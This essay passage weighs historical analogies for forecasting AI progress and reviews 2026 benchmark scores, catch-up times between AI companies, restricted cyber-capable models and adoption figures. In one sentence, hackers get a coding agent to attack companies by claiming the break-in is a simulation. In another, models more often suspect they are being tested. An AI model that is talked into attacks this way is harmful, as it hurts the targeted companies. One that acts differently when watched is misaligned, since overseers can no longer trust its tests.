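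When cases fail this test, people can always propose another reference class. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". One participant in the debate compared belief in an AI revolution to religious beliefs in a coming new world, which he thought had always been wrong. Hanson compared AI to earlier accelerations in growth. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a reference class, he would pick the origin of life and the arrival of human design. Those cases would make almost any forecast based on ordinary progress look too cautious.

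Hanson used the growth rates of past eras to predict that the next era would have a doubling time of one to two weeks. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and that of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Each later era doubled between about 57 and 267 times as fast as the one before it. Dividing 15 years by those ratios gives between three weeks and three months, so people who accept Hanson's reference class can still disagree about the forecast.

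Yudkowsky would rather ask how a thing works than what it resembles. One of his examples is a computer chip, which adds numbers because its designers understood addition and arranged the transistors to do it, not because it resembles an abacus. In 2008 he also made fun of people who expected a neural network to become intelligent because it resembled the brain. A later reader remarked that this had "aged poorly", since today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Yudkowsky was right that the resemblance proved nothing, but the people who trusted it got further than anyone who waited for a full explanation of intelligence.

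Hanson's *Abstraction, Not Analogy* argues that which similarities matter depends on the purpose of the comparison, not on whether they are superficial or deep. A hammer and a mask may be alike in texture and colour, which matters to someone choosing a wall decoration but does not help in working out what each would weigh in a toolbox. Hanson thinks economists' studies of innovation and growth have identified the features that matter for AI. Yudkowsky thinks those studies leave out what is new about a machine that improves itself.

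Energy history offers support for reasoning from causes and for reasoning from past cases. Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could release atomic energy when no past case suggested that anyone would manage it. But Palmer used the theory of heat to calculate a limit on steam engine performance that Cornish engines had already exceeded. Groves also reasoned from causes when he mistakenly expected the Soviet bomb to take up to twenty years. Reasoning from causes is probably most reliable when people can check each step separately, as physicists could with fission.

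In 2021 Kokotajlo, once enthusiastic about the outside view, proposed that people stop using the phrase. He had heard it used for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a bias and rejecting an idea because it sounded strange, and he guessed that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The good results for homework and curricula had led people to trust other methods called by the same name, which nobody had tested. Others thought it would be enough to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". Either change would help, because a reader could then ask which cases the writer had in mind and why.

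### What a defensible analogy states

Someone who predicts from a historical case should state four things.

An analogy's mechanism is whatever produced the result in the past and is supposed to produce it again. For example, someone might argue that rivals could not copy the bomb because they lacked uranium, and that they will not be able to copy advanced AI because they lack chips. Other people can check both halves of that argument, whereas "AI is like the bomb" contains no mechanism to check.

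Forecasters have to fix the measure before anyone looks at the results. If they predict that one company will have a long lead, they should state which capability they mean and how many months would count as long.

A rival case has a similar mechanism but a different outcome. For example, anyone who cites the four-year US monopoly on the atomic bomb should also explain why AI will not follow the pattern of the dreadnought, a British battleship design that Germany soon matched.

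The last requirement is to name an observation that would count against the analogy. Lodge named none in 1965. If the United States had stayed out of Vietnam and no world war had followed, he could have said that one was still coming. Forecasters need to meet this requirement, unlike people who use history only to suggest questions or warn of dangers, as many of the writers in Hatz's review do.

Someone who predicts that the first company to automate AI research will gain lasting power could agree to drop the prediction if copying speeds up as much as research does.

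## Which past transition does AI resemble so far?

By December 2026, competition among AI companies looked more like the naval races that followed the first ironclads than like the American atomic monopoly, because rivals usually caught up with a new leading model within months. Whether AI's abilities have jumped is less clear, since one well-known test shows an enormous leap in 2026 while an index of many tests shows almost none.

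### The leap on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisation first tested the games on about 500 members of the public to find out how many moves people need. People can solve all the games.

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize called this a "noticeable step-function change", though it does not claim that Astra can learn any skill a person can.

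Astra's score depended heavily on the software that connected it to the games. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. A second set-up uses features OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. In this set-up, Astra scored 99.9 per cent, and 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

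OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many news reports later compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the standard set-up and that TNW had published the comparison too. Even on the standard set-up, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in about two months.

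### The steady index

Epoch AI, a research group, computes the Epoch Capabilities Index from more than 50 benchmarks. The best score has risen almost linearly, by about 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first models trained to reason at length before answering. A line from o1-mini's score at that rate reaches about 164 in September 2026.

According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra scored 166. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released two days earlier, scored 164. Two points represent about seven weeks of progress at the usual rate, so Astra was about seven weeks ahead of its trend by the same method that put the atomic bomb seven thousand years ahead.

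The largest step in the index since GPT-4 was probably o1-mini, which scored 136.6. The previous record, from June 2024, was 130.0. Records had been rising by about three points a year, so o1-mini was roughly two years ahead of the trend, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. However, Epoch AI finds that progress sped up in April 2024, and that the best score has since risen almost twice as fast as before.

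A steady index and a leaping test score can both be right. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which gives the score to expect from a model at any point on the index. In its simplest form the curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's index value, D is the value at which a model would score 50 per cent, and a is the steepness of the curve. If a is large, a small rise in C takes a model from failing nearly everything to passing nearly everything.

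Claude Opus 4.6, the model that scored 0.5 per cent, has an index value of about 155. A curve that passes through its score and Astra's needs a steepness of about 0.53. Two other models allow a rough check:

| Model | Index | Score on the curve | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161 | 11% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162 | 14% | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 63% | 62.7% |

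The curve fits Sol fairly well and Opus 5 poorly. But it is so steep that a gain of only about eight index points takes a model from 10 to 90 per cent, and the index normally rises that much in seven months. Aircraft took the transatlantic record in 1919 in much the same way.

An average of many benchmarks can also hide a jump in one important ability, and a point on the index has no fixed practical value. The index may have started rising faster in late 2026. Globaia, which uses Epoch's data, puts the best score at 174, eight points above Astra's September score. At the usual rate, that gain would have taken seven months. However, part of it may come from a revised scale, since Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122 and one of Epoch's tables gives it 126.

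### From a launch to a usable quantity

Software can become widely available very soon after its first demonstration. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for some organisations on the day of the launch and for all paying ChatGPT customers within days. By comparison, the United States had only nine atomic bombs a year after Hiroshima, and steam engines took most of a century to supply a fifth of Britain's industrial power.

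Cost has fallen quickly too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the November version beat the September one on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. The comparison is OpenAI's own, but the company also cut its listed prices by 20 per cent.

Companies can now use many copies of a model together. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 AI agents for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system. Few customers could afford to do this often. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) remark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2's price is already too high to justify for many tasks.

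### How soon rivals catch up

GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader up to June 2026, of which this was the first. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

That description exaggerates how often one company lost the lead to another, because in about half of these cases a company replaced its own model. In the scores that Epoch AI published later, OpenAI held the record on 596 of the 635 days from 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026, and Google held it on the other 39, in two short spells.

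A company can stay on top for most of two years without being far ahead. In Epoch's scores, another company matched each of the 12 records between o1-mini and GPT-5.5 Pro within seven months. The median time was about three and a half months, and the shortest was 16 days.

| Lead | Length |
|---|---|
| British steam warships over China's | more than 25 years |
| American atomic bomb over the Soviet one | 49 months |
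| British dreadnought over Germany's | almost three years |
| French armoured warship over Britain's | about a year |
| American AI models over Chinese ones, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Closed AI models over open-weight ones, average in 2026 | 4 months |
| Record-setting AI model over the next company's, median | 3.5 months |

Small differences in score can considerably change the AI catch-up times. Claude Opus 4.6 came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5.2 Pro's score after eight weeks, but no model from another company matched that score until ten weeks later. Epoch AI's seven-month average for China covers gaps of four to 14 months.

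Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the leading models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also puts the gap at eight points, which the leading models would take about seven months to gain at their usual pace, so four months may understate the distance. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, fits the four-month figure. It scored 157 in July 2026, about four months after the first American model to pass that level appeared in March.

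These figures also bear on Kokotajlo's question of whether faster research makes a lead worth more. GPT-4 led for almost a year when records were rising by about three points a year, so its lead amounted to about three points of progress. At 14 points a year, a lead of three and a half months amounts to about four. Leads have become much shorter, but the progress made during them has hardly grown, as one would expect if rivals catch up faster when research speeds up. However, GPT-4 is only one case, and the next few leads could look different.

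The order also depends on the kind of work. In September Astra led the index overall and in mathematics, where it scored 170, but Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering, 167 to 164. In November Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another widely used index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Gemini still beat it on a test of business workflows. Later that month, GPT-6.2 Astra came first in Kan and colleagues' test, but they rated it poor at software engineering.

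### Models that few people may use

The closest thing to a monopoly in this period was in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and it did not offer the model to the public. It gave access to partners in its Project Glasswing programme, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first.

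The partners seem to have used the time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Other capable models were also available by then, so Mythos may not account for the whole increase. Still, this first use of the advantage was mainly defensive, since disclosing a flaw lets its owner repair it.

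Frederick Kempe of the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, compared the rise of AI to the Second Industrial Revolution, when electricity, steel and chemicals changed the balance between states. He called Mythos a more important geopolitical warning than the war around Iran, because he saw it as a sign of a world that favours whoever uses AI first. But he reported that a senior American official had told him OpenAI and Google were not far behind.

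The official seems to have been right about OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into step by step. In May it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack as often as Mythos Preview had in April. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, so on this measure Anthropic's publicly known lead lasted only weeks. Its full lead was longer, since the Glasswing partners were already using Mythos before the announcement. Two models that succeed equally often on a simulated network may perform differently against real defenders.

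OpenAI later restricted two of its own models. In September it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk, and Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of writing attacks on software. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers can use the full version. In November OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. During testing, GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.

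Anthropic now sells one underlying model in two versions. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, which passes blocked cyber and biology requests to an older model. Organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, which has no such blocks. But Mediasat notes that on most of Anthropic's own tests of how well models find vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 is only about as good as Opus 5.5, the model the company recommends for everyday work.

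These restrictions are more like Boulton & Watt's control over who could use its engine than like the American atomic monopoly. AI companies choose their customers, but a refused customer may soon find another supplier. The companies also lack Watt's protection, because no patent stops a rival from training an equally capable model. Restricting the best models doesn't prevent all misuse either. In August hackers used the coding agent Cursor to attack seven companies after telling it that a break-in was a simulation.

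### Adoption, output and revenue

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census Bureau surveys that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis discussed in August 2026. At that rate, half of all firms would be using AI by early 2031, about eight years after ChatGPT appeared. Electric motors did not supply half of factory power until almost four decades after Edison's first power stations. The comparison overstates AI's relative speed, because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for very little, whereas the figure for motors measures the share of power they supplied.

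Greater use of AI has not yet produced a similar rise in finished work. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September, found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. This looks like an early stage of electrification, when factories used better motors to drive the same looms. It may also mean that much of the additional code had little value.

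The best models still fall short on ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored highest on Epoch's index. Epoch's research may be harder than most office work, but these results are better evidence of the models' usefulness than another benchmark record would be.

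Revenue has grown much faster than adoption. Axios reported in September, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's sales were running at nearly $70 billion a year, compared with just over $20 billion in 2025. Reuters reported, from one source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If these figures are right, the two companies' combined revenue equals less than half a per cent of American output, and some of it comes from customers abroad. Steam engines earned 2.2 per cent of Britain's national income in the late nineteenth century.

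Both companies can use the money to buy chips and hire researchers, but their sales are similar, so neither gains much advantage over the other. Nobody can yet judge how long such power lasts, since Mythos Preview became public knowledge only in April.

### What public figures miss

Epoch dates a lead from a model's public release, but companies have their models earlier. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that selected partners used Fable 5.2 for some time before its launch, and that a start-up had used a non-public Anthropic model to obtain a mathematical proof. If one company waits three months to release a model and its rival waits one, the rival may release first despite reaching the same capability later.

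Tests may also have become less reliable. Anthropic says that, compared with its other recent models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often express a suspicion that they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

None of these figures include secret government work. A chart of published progress in explosives drawn in June 1945 would have shown no sign of the atomic bomb, although the American government had already spent most of the Manhattan Project's budget. Outsiders might notice the chips and electricity that a large AI project would need, but they could not tell from a data centre what its models can do.

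A later threshold could also end the pattern of short leads. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model with a "High" rating for speeding up AI development. METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the pace of the company's progress. If AI assistance let one company pull further ahead, its rivals would take longer and longer to match each new record. Outsiders could see this only if the company kept releasing its best models.
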